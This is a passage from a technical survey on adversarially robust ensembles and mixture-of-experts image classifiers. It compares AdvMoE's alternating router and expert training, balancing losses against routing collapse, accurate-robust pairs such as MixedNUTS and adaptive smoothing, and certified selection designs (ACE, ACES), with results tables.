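Choosing one of the networks at random seems to help less than averaging their outputs. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested this with eight independently trained networks, each robust on about 62% of images under Euclidean attacks. The gain was less than three points. The paper recommends such networks as a baseline for future ensemble methods.

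In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) compared training the networks separately with training them together. They used wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. They trained one pair of networks separately and averaged them only at test time. They trained another pair together, aiming every attack at the pair's average. They also trained a single, wider network with about as many parameters as a pair.

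The jointly trained pair was more robust than the single network of equal size. Grefenstette and colleagues attribute the pair's robustness to adversarial training of the whole ensemble, rather than to combining networks that were already robust. This fits the theory for probability-weighted composites, where one perturbation can exploit several parts at once, and is evidence against fully separate training. However, Saligrama and Leclerc found that averaging separately trained networks helped under Euclidean attacks.

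Grefenstette and colleagues also tried a router that weighted the networks for each image, but it performed about as well as a simple average. They had trained all the networks the same way, so the router had few differences to use. A router might help more when the networks are trained with different methods. *CAT* (2023) reports that a network trained with standard adversarial training and one trained with TRADES had similar robust accuracy but failed on different images.

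*CAT*'s remedy is to train the two networks side by side so that each learns from the other. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does something similar with two experts that match images to text. One trains against attacks on the match between image and text, the other trains against attacks on the model's internal representation of the image, and extra losses keep the two from becoming too different. Both methods start with differently trained experts but then transfer what each has learned to the other, whereas a router depends on the experts remaining different.

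## Experiments that train and attack the router and the experts separately

Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed study of whether routers or experts fail under attack. They found that a robust router was not enough, because attacks still fooled the experts it chose, and that making the experts robust afterwards weakened the router. Their method, AdvMoE, alternates between training the router and training the experts. The resulting mixtures are about as robust under AutoAttack as a full-sized flat network and need roughly a third of its computation per image.

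### Experts made of channels

Each expert in AdvMoE is a subset of a convolutional layer's channels, the feature maps that the layer produces. The standard version has two experts per layer, each with half the channels. Ten such layers would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pathways through the network. Each layer on a pathway takes half the usual number of channels as input and produces half the usual number as output, so a pathway needs about a quarter of the full network's computation.

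Chen and colleagues compared the mixture with three single networks: the full network from which the experts take their channels, a half-width network the size of one pathway, and a pruned network that uses the same learned subset of channels for every image. They trained all of them with the TRADES loss and two PGD steps per batch. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. The attack budget is 8/255, and the PGD attack uses 50 steps.

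| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full flat network | 82.99% | 50.13% | 44.72% | 0.54 GFLOPs |
| Half-width flat network | 80.18% | 48.12% | 42.24% | 0.14 GFLOPs |
| Pruned flat network | 80.45% | 47.93% | 42.11% | 0.14 GFLOPs |
| Mixture, trained jointly | 78.84% | 45.57% | 40.42% | 0.15 GFLOPs |
| Mixture, AdvMoE | 80.15% | 51.83% | 45.13% | 0.15 GFLOPs |

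Joint training, which updates the routers and experts together, produced a mixture that was 2.55 points less robust under PGD than the half-width network, even though the mixture had many pathways and the half-width network had only one. The mixture was less robust in all 12 combinations of dataset and architecture that Chen and colleagues tried.

### Which part fails

Chen and colleagues adversarially trained only the routers and kept the experts at their ordinary, non-robust weights. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 37.64%. A single fixed choice of channels, also optimised for robustness, reached 20.04%. Choosing a pathway for each image can therefore add a lot of measured robustness without changing the experts' weights. But Chen and colleagues report only PGD results for this model, and the trained routers may have hidden some useful gradients from the attack.

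They also recorded whether each attack changed the routing. They counted the router as having held only if no layer switched to a different expert. Their figures imply this breakdown of the attacked test images:

| | Classified correctly | Misclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router held | 31.74% | 44.53% | 76.27% |
| Router switched | 5.90% | 17.83% | 23.73% |
| Total | 37.64% | 62.36% | 100% |

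The router kept its choice of expert on 76.27% of images, but the mixture classified only 41.6% of those correctly. Where the router switched, accuracy was 24.9%. Raising that to 41.6% would have increased the mixture's robust accuracy by only four points. Most of the remaining weakness was in the experts, as expected, since they had never trained on attacked images.

Starting from this model, Chen and colleagues adversarially trained the experts as well. The mixture became more robust overall, but its routers withstood attacks less often than before. They conclude that a router does not automatically stay robust when the experts change.

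There are two possible reasons for this. First, if a layer's router takes features computed by earlier experts as input, retraining those experts changes that input. Second, PGD perturbs images to raise the classification loss, and while the experts were fragile it could do so largely without disturbing the routing. Once the experts were robust, misleading the router may have become the easier way to raise the loss. If so, the 76.27% may overstate how robust the router was to begin with. An attack aimed only at the routing, run before and after the experts' training, would help to separate the two explanations.

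The distinction matters for composites made of fully separate networks. In Ma and colleagues' design, the coarse network takes the original pixels as input, so retraining a fine network cannot change which group the coarse network picks for an image. An attacker can still target the coarse network after the fine networks become harder to fool.

### Training the router and experts in alternation

AdvMoE treats the routers' weights $\phi$ as something that should adapt to the experts' weights $\psi$. With $\ell$ as the TRADES loss of the whole mixture, the problem is

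$$\min_{\psi}\; \ell\big(\psi, \phi^*(\psi)\big), \qquad \phi^*(\psi) = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \ell(\psi, \phi).$$

Solving the inner problem fully for every change in the experts would take too long, so the algorithm repeats three short steps:

1. Draw two different batches of training images.
2. Keep the experts fixed, perturb the first batch with PGD against the whole mixture, and update the routers.
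3. Keep the new routers fixed, perturb the second batch with a fresh attack on the whole mixture, and update the experts.

Both levels minimise the same loss, so the best possible solution is the same as for joint training, and only the training procedure differs. In AdvMoE, each part trains against an attack on the current version of the other, and neither has to adjust to a simultaneous change. Chen and colleagues have no proof that this converges, but it converged within 100 epochs in their experiments.

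The alternation roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Joint training with stronger attacks doesn't achieve the same robustness. With ten PGD steps per batch instead of two, the jointly trained ResNet-18 mixture reached 46.79% accuracy under PGD and 41.13% under AutoAttack, well below AdvMoE with two steps. Chen and colleagues did not report joint training with twice as many batches, which would match AdvMoE's use of data more closely.

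### AdvMoE compared with the full network

The next table gives the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, between AdvMoE and the full flat network. The budget was 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 2/255 on the others. Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on CIFAR, with ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10.

| Dataset | Architecture | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
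| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | −2.84 | +1.70 | +0.41 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | +0.78 | +3.98 | +0.76 | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | −2.15 | +3.63 | | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | −4.84 | −4.55 | | 57% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | −0.48 | +0.82 | +0.22 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | −0.04 | +0.92 | +0.12 | 67% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | −4.03 | −1.16 | | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | +0.33 | +1.59 | | 57% |
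| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | −0.50 | +1.82 | | 66% |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | −0.12 | +1.33 | | 65% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | −0.60 | −1.32 | | 63% |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | −2.10 | +1.69 | | 68% |

The mixture is more robust under PGD in nine of the 12 setups. It is less robust with DenseNet on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy is lower in ten of the 12.

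AutoAttack removes most of the gain. Among the setups it was run on, the largest gain, 3.98 points for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, shrinks to 0.76. In all four setups, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the mixture's accuracy more than the flat network's, as one would expect if hard routing obstructs PGD. When Chen and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 networks with ten PGD steps, the AutoAttack gains were even smaller, at 0.15 points for ResNet-18 and 0.24 for the WideResNet. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of such a difference can be as large as 0.7 points.

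So the mixture is about as robust as the full network. Its advantage is clearer over the half-width network, which uses almost the same computation. With ResNet-18, AdvMoE beats that network under AutoAttack by 2.89 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.22 on CIFAR-100, so a choice of pathways does help here. Its clean accuracy is equal on CIFAR-10 and slightly higher on CIFAR-100. Compared with the full network, the mixture saves only computation, because a device running it still has to store every expert.

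All these networks are weak by outside standards. The full ResNet-18 scored 44.72% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, nearly eight points below the ResNet-18 listed on RobustBench that was trained without extra images. A better training recipe might help the flat network and the mixture by different amounts.

The result also depends on the number and width of the experts. Under PGD, the ResNet-18 mixture beat the full network when each layer had fewer than eight experts with 50% to 90% of the channels each. With eight or more experts, each with less than half the channels, it did much worse than the full network. Chen and colleagues suggest that many pathways are hard for the routers to learn robustly and that narrow experts have too little capacity. Using very narrow experts also saves less computation than using a flat network of the same width. With 20% of the channels per expert, the WideResNet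 mixture needed 0.94 GFLOPs per image, compared with 0.21 for the flat network.

### Other tests of alternating training

Zhang and colleagues, who derived the Lipschitz bounds for mixtures, applied AdvMoE's alternating training to four complete ResNet-18s with a router that picks one of them. On CIFAR-10, this mixture's accuracy was 58.67% under PGD and 44.17% under AutoAttack, compared with 52.54% and 38.90% for the same mixture trained jointly with TRADES. But the alternating training lowered clean accuracy from 83.81% to 76.83%. This trade-off is slightly worse than that of a single ResNet-18 in the original TRADES experiments when the penalty weight rose from 1 to 5. RobustBench's single ResNet-18 is more accurate than both mixtures on clean images and under AutoAttack.

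Alternating between training the router and training the experts did not make training stable either. When Zhang and colleagues gave their mixture ordinary adversarial training, clean accuracy dropped by more than 20 points and robust accuracy by more than 10 between epochs 80 and 90. They attribute this to the router switching to a less robust expert. AdvMoE, which alternates, fluctuated in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to train the router's second-choice expert for robustness as well.

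Wang et al. went further in training the parts in turn. Their mixture has four video networks and classifies short clips of human actions. In every epoch they train the router against attacks on its choices, then the weak experts to which such attacks steer the clips, and finally the whole mixture. At a budget of 8/255, these are the results:

| Video classifier | Clean | AutoAttack | Joint attack on router and experts |
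|---|---|---|---|
| Flat network, adversarial training | 54.51% | 23.30% | |
| Mixture, adversarial training | 49.23% | 21.43% | 6.15% |
| Mixture, only the whole trained, with the new attack | 51.65% | 22.64% | 9.78% |
| Mixture, router, weak experts and whole in turn | 54.29% | 34.29% | 33.96% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of training the router and the weak experts first, which added 11.7 points under AutoAttack and 24.2 points under the joint attack, and also raised clean accuracy. This is the strongest evidence that training the parts individually can help, provided that the whole network is trained afterwards. The comparison with the flat network is less conclusive because Wang et al. trained their mixture, but not the flat network, with an extra penalty on outputs that change quickly.

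Results from language models are mixed. In *MoE-RBench*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two mixtures to judge whether one sentence follows from another, updating the routers and experts alternately. Accuracy on ordinary text, without any attack, was 88.59% for one model and 82.56% for the other, compared with 88.72% and 84.82% with joint training. They suspect that language-model mixtures are too sparse for the simple version of the method. However, *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that alternation beat joint training at making such models resist harmful requests.

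### Where the expert layers sit

Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, used the same layers for all images in most of the network and added experts in only one or two places. The experts replaced either a single convolutional layer or a residual block (two or three convolutional layers with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output). They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with seven PGD steps, usually with four experts per expert layer.

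In ResNet-18, the experts worked best in the second block of the last stage, close to the output. Replacing both blocks of that stage was not consistently better and sometimes lowered clean accuracy. Whole blocks worked more reliably as experts than single convolutional layers. With adversarial training, the better mixtures were more robust than the flat network and at least as accurate on clean images, but with ordinary training the experts made little difference.

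Moving from top-1 routing to top-2, which takes a weighted sum of the two highest-ranked experts' outputs, consistently raised robust accuracy. Using more than two experts per image added little. One likely benefit of top-2 routing is that the output no longer jumps when the first and second experts swap ranks, since both are active before and after the swap. It jumps only when a third expert replaces the second. Part of the gain may also come from averaging two experts' outputs.

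Pavlitska and colleagues tested with 20-step PGD and with AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack. They did not run the full AutoAttack, and their gains could shrink under it, as AdvMoE's did.

### Routing collapse

A router can end up sending nearly all images to a few experts, a failure known as routing collapse. An expert that happens to receive more images early in training improves faster, so the router sends it even more, while the other experts receive few images and learn little. *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts* explains that the router's training signal comes only from the experts it selects. The router therefore can't easily learn whether a different expert would have done better.

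Designers usually add a balancing loss to prevent this. Pavlitska and colleagues compared two. The entropy loss is

$$L_{\text{entropy}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i \ln P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the total router weight over a batch. With four experts, it is −1.39 if all have equal shares and 0 if one expert has everything. The switch loss, in its usual form, is

$$L_{\text{switch}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, p_i,$$

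where $f_i$ is the fraction of inputs sent to expert $i$ and $p_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. Equal use of all the experts gives a loss of 1.

In a mixture with eight experts, the switch loss did not prevent collapse under either ordinary or adversarial training. The entropy loss kept several experts active and gave higher robust accuracy in nearly all configurations.

The formulas may explain this. Suppose a top-1 router gives four experts average probabilities of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, and ranks the first expert highest on every image. That expert receives all the images, but the switch loss is only 4 × 1 × 0.28 = 1.12, close to its value of 1 for perfect balance. The entropy loss takes its worst possible value if it is computed only from the weights of selected experts.

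### Single experts that beat the whole mixture

Pavlitska and colleagues also switched off the router and sent every test image through one fixed expert. In mixtures trained with the entropy loss, no single expert was as robust as the full mixture, as one would expect if the experts had specialised. With the switch loss, however, some experts were each more robust alone than the full mixture in three of the five mixture sizes. These experts reached about 25% accuracy under PGD in the mixtures of four and 16, and about 22% in the mixture of 32. The best were up to 7.5 points above the flat baseline.

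The mixture's lower robustness is a failure of routing, because a router could match the best expert by choosing it every time. The router learned to choose well on clean images, where it generally did at least as well as a fixed expert, but it did not learn to choose the experts that best withstand an attack.

Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that some experts became robust because collapse concentrated adversarial training on them. This is hard to reconcile with the mixture's lower robustness. If the router had sent most attacked images to these experts, the mixture should have been about as robust as they were. Either the attack steered images away from them, or the router seldom used them to begin with.

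The second explanation is plausible because the shortcut in each residual block passes features on even if the block has learned little. A rarely used expert would also have had less chance to overfit during adversarial training. Comparing each expert's robustness with its share of the training images would test this explanation.

With one expert fixed, the network is a ResNet-18, the same architecture as the flat baseline. The 7.5 points therefore show that a single ResNet-18 can be much more robust than this baseline was, and are not evidence that combining experts helps. Chen and colleagues trained a flat ResNet-18 that scored 27.23% on CIFAR-100 under 50 PGD steps, slightly more than the best of these experts, though the two teams' attacks may not be fully comparable.

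Pavlitska and colleagues propose routers that take the experts' robustness into account. One way is to restrict which experts the router may choose, as *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) does. Looser restrictions there let an attacker steer images to a vulnerable expert and fool it at the same time. Another way is to make the router's choices more stable. Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues did this for a vision transformer with top-1 routing in *Robustifying Routers Against Input Perturbations for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Vision Transformers* (2025), and the model's clean ImageNet accuracy rose from 75.23% to 75.92%. They illustrate the steadier routing with random noise, which is a much weaker test than an attack.

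A designer can also train the experts to cope when the router chooses badly. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) trained a language model with more weight on the experts that had the highest losses. This cut by 4.3% the extra loss from forcing the model to use middle-ranked experts and, in a larger model, raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 0.6625 to 0.6767. They imposed the misrouting by a fixed rule and did not search for inputs that would cause it, so this was not an adversarial test.

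## Pairing an accurate network with a robust one

On CIFAR-100, the best single robust network classifies 75.22% of clean images correctly, while an ordinary network can reach 91.38%. Some composites pair a robust network with an accurate one that has no robustness, to recover part of that difference. Both networks cover every class. Designers train them independently or use published ones, so the two can differ in architecture, size and training data.

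The best of these methods recovered between a third and a half of the lost clean accuracy and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about one point. No pair was more robust under AutoAttack than its robust member alone.

### A weighted sum of probabilities

The basic composite in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* gives class $k$ the probability

$$(1-\alpha)\,g_k(x) + \alpha\,h_k(x),$$

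where $g_k$ is the accurate network's probability for the class, $h_k$ is the robust network's, and $\alpha$ is the robust network's weight.

An attacker can make the accurate network give a wrong class a probability of almost 1. That class scores at least about $1-\alpha$ in the mix, while the true class scores at most about $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below one half, the wrong class wins however confident the robust network is. If $\alpha$ is at least one half, the lemma behind the dual model of Zhang and colleagues applies, and the robust network's answer is safe if it leads by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

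This argument holds for mixed probabilities but not for mixed logits, the raw scores that a network computes before the softmax. A fooled network can shift the mixed probabilities by at most $1-\alpha$, but logits have no upper limit, so one network's logits could far outweigh the other's.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.7$, so the robust network needs a lead of 0.43 to be safe:

| Image | Accurate network | Robust network | Mix |
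|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, attacked | dog 0.99, cat 0.01 | cat 0.75, dog 0.15 | **cat 0.528**, dog 0.402 |
| Cat, attacked | dog 0.99, cat 0.01 | cat 0.50, dog 0.30 | cat 0.353, **dog 0.507** |
| Deer, clean | deer 0.99, horse 0.01 | horse 0.45, deer 0.35 | **deer 0.542**, horse 0.318 |

In the first row, the robust network favors the correct class by 0.60, enough to outweigh the fooled accurate network. In the second, its margin for the correct class is only 0.20, and the combined prediction is wrong. In the third, the robust network misclassifies a clean image, but its confidence is so low that the accurate network outweighs it and the combined prediction is correct.

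The pair therefore works well only if the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on a clean image. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* reports this pattern for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network's median lead over the runner-up class was 0.933 on attacked images that it classified correctly and 0.378 on clean images that it misclassified. A weight of 0.6 requires a lead of 0.67, which falls between the two medians.

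The accurate network's confidence is no use for this purpose. Its average confidence margin was 0.982 on clean images it classified correctly and 0.986 on AutoAttack images it misclassified.

### A weight that changes with the image

Adaptive smoothing replaces the fixed weight with one that a third network chooses for each image. This mixing network, based on a ResNet-18, takes intermediate features from both classifiers as input. It is trained to give the robust network a high weight for most attacked images and a low weight for clean ones. The two classifiers stay frozen during this training.

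With a perfect choice of weights, the pair would be right whenever either network is right. Such weights exist if no image is within the budget of two test images from different classes. But the proof uses the true label to set the weights, so it doesn't show that a network could learn to set them.

The mixing network defends mainly against attacks like those it trained on. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, the robust network alone had 69.17% clean accuracy and 36.98% under AutoAttack. The researchers first trained the mixing network on PGD attacks that did not use its gradients. The pair then scored 40.04% under that attack, 30.59% when PGD also used the mixing network's gradients, and 23.54% under AutoAttack. Training the mixing network on the two PGD-based attacks in AutoAttack raised the pair's AutoAttack accuracy to 32.94%, with 80.90% clean accuracy. Compared with the robust network alone,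 the pair gained 11.7 points on clean images and lost 4.0 under AutoAttack.

The trade-off was worse on CIFAR-10 with the original TRADES network as the robust member. Clean accuracy rose from 84.92% to 91.51%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 53.09% to 42.78%. Adding an attack designed to lower the robust network's weight reduced that accuracy only slightly further, to 42.66%.

### Changing the robust network's confidence

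Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) drop the mixing network in *MixedNUTS*. They found the same confidence pattern in a range of published robust networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and exaggerate it with a formula that has only three parameters.

The first step is to convert the accurate network's output to a probability of 1 for its top class and 0 for all others. This does little harm under attack, because the network is already almost certain of its wrong answer, and it gives full weight to the network's correct answers on clean images.

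After this change, the pair always returns one of its two members' answers. If the robust network picks class $y$ and the accurate network picks a different class $j$, the robust network wins exactly when

$$h_y(x) - h_j(x) > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

Although the formula is a weighted sum, the result is the same as hard routing, with the robust network's own confidence as the router.

Bai and colleagues then transform the robust network's logits. They rescale the logits for each image to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For each rescaled logit $z$, they compute

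$$u = \mathrm{GELU}(z + c), \qquad z' = s\,|u|^p\,\mathrm{sgn}(u),$$

and apply the softmax to the values $z'$. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The power $p$ shrinks small values and enlarges large ones.

The parameters for CIFAR-100 are $s = 0.612$, $c = -2.14$, $p = 3.57$ and $\alpha = 0.986$, so a lead of just 0.014 is enough for the robust network to determine the prediction. Suppose its two highest rescaled logits are 4 and 2. The transformation changes them to about 5.0 and 0, and the logits for the other 98 classes also end up near 0. The lead after the softmax is about 0.60, so the robust network determines the prediction. If the two highest logits are 3.0 and 2.8, they become 0.16 and 0.05, the lead is about 0.001, and the accurate network determines the prediction. The accurate network still matters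 when $\alpha$ is close to 1, because the transformation reduces many of the robust network's leads to almost nothing.

To choose the parameters, Bai and colleagues attack the robust network alone on 1,000 images and record its logits. For each of 512 combinations of $s$, $p$ and $c$, they set $\alpha$ so that 98.5% of the correctly classified attacked images keep a sufficient lead (99% for ImageNet). They then choose the combination for which the fewest mistakes on clean images have such a lead. The attack took about an hour on one graphics card for CIFAR-100 and under three hours for ImageNet. The search takes seconds on a laptop.

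The robust network's confidence in its wrong answers limits the method. Even with the best parameters from the search, the accurate network could not overrule at least 67% of the robust network's mistakes on clean CIFAR-10 images and 50% on clean CIFAR-100 images. The exact form of the transformation matters less, since replacing GELU with a linear function raised the CIFAR-100 figure by only 0.4 points and left the CIFAR-10 figure unchanged.

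### Accuracy, robustness and cost

The next table compares each pair with its robust member alone. The attacks have a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean | AutoAttack | Parameters | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust network A | 93.25% | 70.69% | 267 million | 78 GFLOPs |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive smoothing with A | 95.23% | 68.06% | 567 million | 117 GFLOPs |
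| CIFAR-10 | Robust network B | 93.27% | 71.07% | 267 million | 121 GFLOPs |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS with B | 95.19% | 69.71% | 500 million | 151 GFLOPs |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust network | 75.22% | 42.67% | 267 million | 78 GFLOPs |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% | 567 million | 117 GFLOPs |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% | 500 million | 108 GFLOPs |
| ImageNet | Robust network | 78.92% | 59.56% | 198 million | 68 GFLOPs |
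| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% | 395 million | 137 GFLOPs |

The accurate members score 98.50% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 91.38% on CIFAR-100 and 86.18% on ImageNet, and 0% under AutoAttack on all three.

Pairing works best on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS gains 7.86 points of accuracy on clean images and loses 0.87 under attack, while adaptive smoothing gains 9.99 and loses 3.95. On CIFAR-10, where there is less clean accuracy to recover, MixedNUTS gains 1.92 points and loses 1.36. RobustBench's most robust single network has since surpassed both CIFAR-10 pairs in robustness but not in clean accuracy, and it could itself be the robust member of a new pair.

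These AutoAttack figures for MixedNUTS come from a version of the attack adapted to the pair. The conversion to probabilities of 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, and the transformation of the logits can also obstruct gradients. Bai and colleagues therefore took gradients from a smoother version of the pair that partly bypasses the transformation. Without the bypass, AutoAttack would have left the CIFAR-100 pair with 42.97% accuracy rather than 41.80%, which would have looked like a small gain in robustness over the single network.

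Bai and colleagues put the extra computation as low as 24.79%, but that figure is for CIFAR-10, where the robust network already uses an unusually large amount of computation. The increase is 39% on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet the pair needs twice the computation of the robust network alone. The number of parameters nearly doubles on all three datasets.

The pairs also benefit from extra data. The accurate CIFAR networks started from a published network that other researchers had pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of labelled photographs far larger than either CIFAR dataset, and were then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The robust networks did not use this collection. Some of the gain in clean accuracy may come from the extra data, although one attraction of the method is that it can use such a network without making it robust.

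Tests with TRADES networks remove that advantage. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* mixes two WideResNet-34-10s with a fixed weight, one trained ordinarily and the other trained using TRADES with a penalty weight of 6. At the same clean accuracy, the mix was clearly more robust under 20-step PGD than single networks trained with penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.3. A method that varies the training budget from image to image matched the mix in one case, with 89.19% clean and 53.73% robust accuracy, so a better-trained single network can sometimes do as well.

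Bai and colleagues also trained a larger TRADES network that matched a MixedNUTS pair in parameters and computation. It was no better than the original TRADES network, and the pair had a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than both. They suspect that the training schedule did not suit the larger network, so the test doesn't fully rule out size as an explanation for the pair's advantage.

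An average of two moderately robust networks would be another useful baseline. Saligrama and Leclerc gained 5.7 points of clean accuracy by averaging, but their result is not directly comparable because they used eight networks and a Euclidean perturbation budget.

Some outside evidence supports pairing. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* cites tests by the team behind OODRobustBench, a benchmark of robustness under changed conditions. In those tests, a mixed classifier was more accurate on clean images than its robust member and more robust to kinds of attack not used in training.

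### Certifying the choice of network

Two related designs replace the weighted sum with an explicit choice and prove that some of the answers are robust. The first is ACE, by Müller and colleagues. A selection model $S$ sends each image either to a certified network $C$, whose robustness a program can prove, or to an accurate network $A$ without such proofs:

$$F(x) = S(x)\,C(x) + \big(1-S(x)\big)\,A(x), \qquad S(x)\in\{0,1\}.$$

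Whether the answer has a certificate depends on what $S$ does across the whole set of images that the attacker could produce from $x$:

- If $S$ provably chooses $C$ for every image in the set, the composite is identical to $C$ there. A certificate for $C$ is then a certificate for the composite.
- If $S$ provably chooses $A$ throughout, the composite needs a certificate for $A$.
- If neither choice is provable, an attacker might be able to switch between the networks. The composite is still safe if both networks provably give the same class throughout the set, but this again requires a certificate for $A$.

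Certifying $A$ is rarely possible, because the proof methods work poorly on large networks that were not trained for them. The published code, eth-sri's *ACE*, attempts it by default, but the instructions recommend turning this off. In practice, only the first case yields a certificate, so the composite can never certify more images than $C$ alone. ACE also certifies the selection, unlike the cascades that Mangal and colleagues criticised, in which a small perturbation can change which network's prediction is used.

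The selection model $S$ can be a separate network or a rule based on the entropy of $C$'s output, which is low when $C$ concentrates its probability on a few classes. The rule chooses $C$ only when this entropy is below a threshold. Designers train $A$ and $C$ first. The ACE instructions then suggest initializing the selection network with $C$'s weights or, for the entropy rule, retraining $C$ with an entropy term added to its loss.

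ACES, by Horváth and colleagues, applies the same idea to randomized smoothing. It takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of the image for both $S$ and $C$, while $A$ sees only the original image. Let $p_S$ be a lower bound on the probability that $S$ chooses $C$ for a noisy copy, and $p_C$ a lower bound on the probability of the class that $C$ returns most often. If both exceed one half, the composite's answer is safe within a Euclidean distance of

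$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\min(p_S, p_C)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_S = 0.90$ and $p_C = 0.98$, the selection is safe up to 0.64 and the class up to 1.03, so the composite is safe up to 0.64.

The bounds come from random samples, so each could be wrong. Horváth and colleagues allow a 0.05% chance of error for each, which keeps the overall chance at or below 0.1%.

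Sampling can also leave $S$ so evenly split that its choice on the original image is uncertain, which does not happen in ACE. ACES then checks whether $A$ and the smoothed $C$ agree. If they do and the bound for $C$ is high enough, the composite returns their shared answer, because the choice of network makes no difference on the original image. The certified distance is zero, because nothing is known about $A$ on perturbed images. If the networks disagree, the composite abstains.

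### Results for certified pairs

On CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, ACE reached 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy. Müller and colleagues report that earlier certified methods lost much more clean accuracy at similar certified accuracy.

Horváth and colleagues tested ACES on ImageNet with a ResNet50 as the certified network and a larger EfficientNet-B7 as the accurate one. The results below use the entropy rule on 500 test images, with entropy scaled from 0 to 1. The last three columns give certified accuracy at different Euclidean distances.

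| Classifier | Noise $\sigma$ | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate network alone | none | 83.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Certified network alone | 0.5 | 57.2% | 51.6% | 48.8% | 42.2% |
| ACES, threshold 0.3 | 0.5 | 68.8% | 48.4% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| ACES, threshold 0.2 | 0.5 | 75.4% | 43.6% | 41.2% | 35.8% |
| ACES, threshold 0.1 | 0.5 | 80.0% | 33.6% | 32.6% | 28.2% |
| Certified network alone | 0.25 | 68.8% | 58.4% | 49.0% | 0% |
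| ACES, threshold 0.3 | 0.25 | 78.6% | 54.6% | 45.6% | 0% |

With noise of 0.5, a threshold of 0.3 raises clean accuracy by 11.6 points and lowers certified accuracy by three to four points. Lower thresholds send more images to the accurate network. At 0.1, the composite provably chooses the certified network on only 45% of the unperturbed images, so most of its high clean accuracy comes from answers with no guarantee.

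A designer who wants more clean accuracy could instead use a single certified network with less noise. The network with noise of 0.25 has the same clean accuracy as the first ACES row, 68.8%, and its certified accuracy is ten points higher at a distance of 0.25 but zero at 1.0. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, sampling can establish only that the probability of that class is at least about 0.9999, which limits the certified distance to roughly 3.8 times $\sigma$, or 0.95 for this network. The composite therefore beats this network only at large distances. For small distances, the last row is a better choice, since it adds 9.8 points of clean accuracy to the low-noise network and loses at most 3.8 points of certified accuracy.

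The two noise levels in the table use different training methods, and each certified accuracy, measured on 500 images, has a standard error of about two percentage points. But the overall advantage of ACES does not depend on the large accurate network. When Horváth and colleagues replaced it with a second ResNet50, ACES still had a larger average certified distance than single networks of similar clean accuracy.

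The accurate network adds almost no computation compared with smoothing. It runs once per image, while the certified network classifies 100,000 noisy copies. The entropy rule uses the outputs for those same copies, so it needs no additional network. Evaluating 500 ImageNet images took 23.8 hours on one graphics card, or nearly three minutes per image, and the 500 CIFAR-10 images took 10.8 hours. Both times cover more than 100 thresholds, which Horváth and colleagues could compare without rerunning the networks.

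### Why pairing does better than dividing the classes

Ma and colleagues wanted the HAR network to increase robustness. Pairing an accurate network with a robust one has an easier goal, which is to regain clean accuracy while giving up some robustness. Even so, the contrast on CIFAR-100 is large. The HAR network lost about ten points of clean accuracy with no measurable gain in robustness, while MixedNUTS gained nearly eight points of clean accuracy and lost less than one point of robustness. The explanations that follow are inferences, because the two sets of experiments used different networks and attacks.

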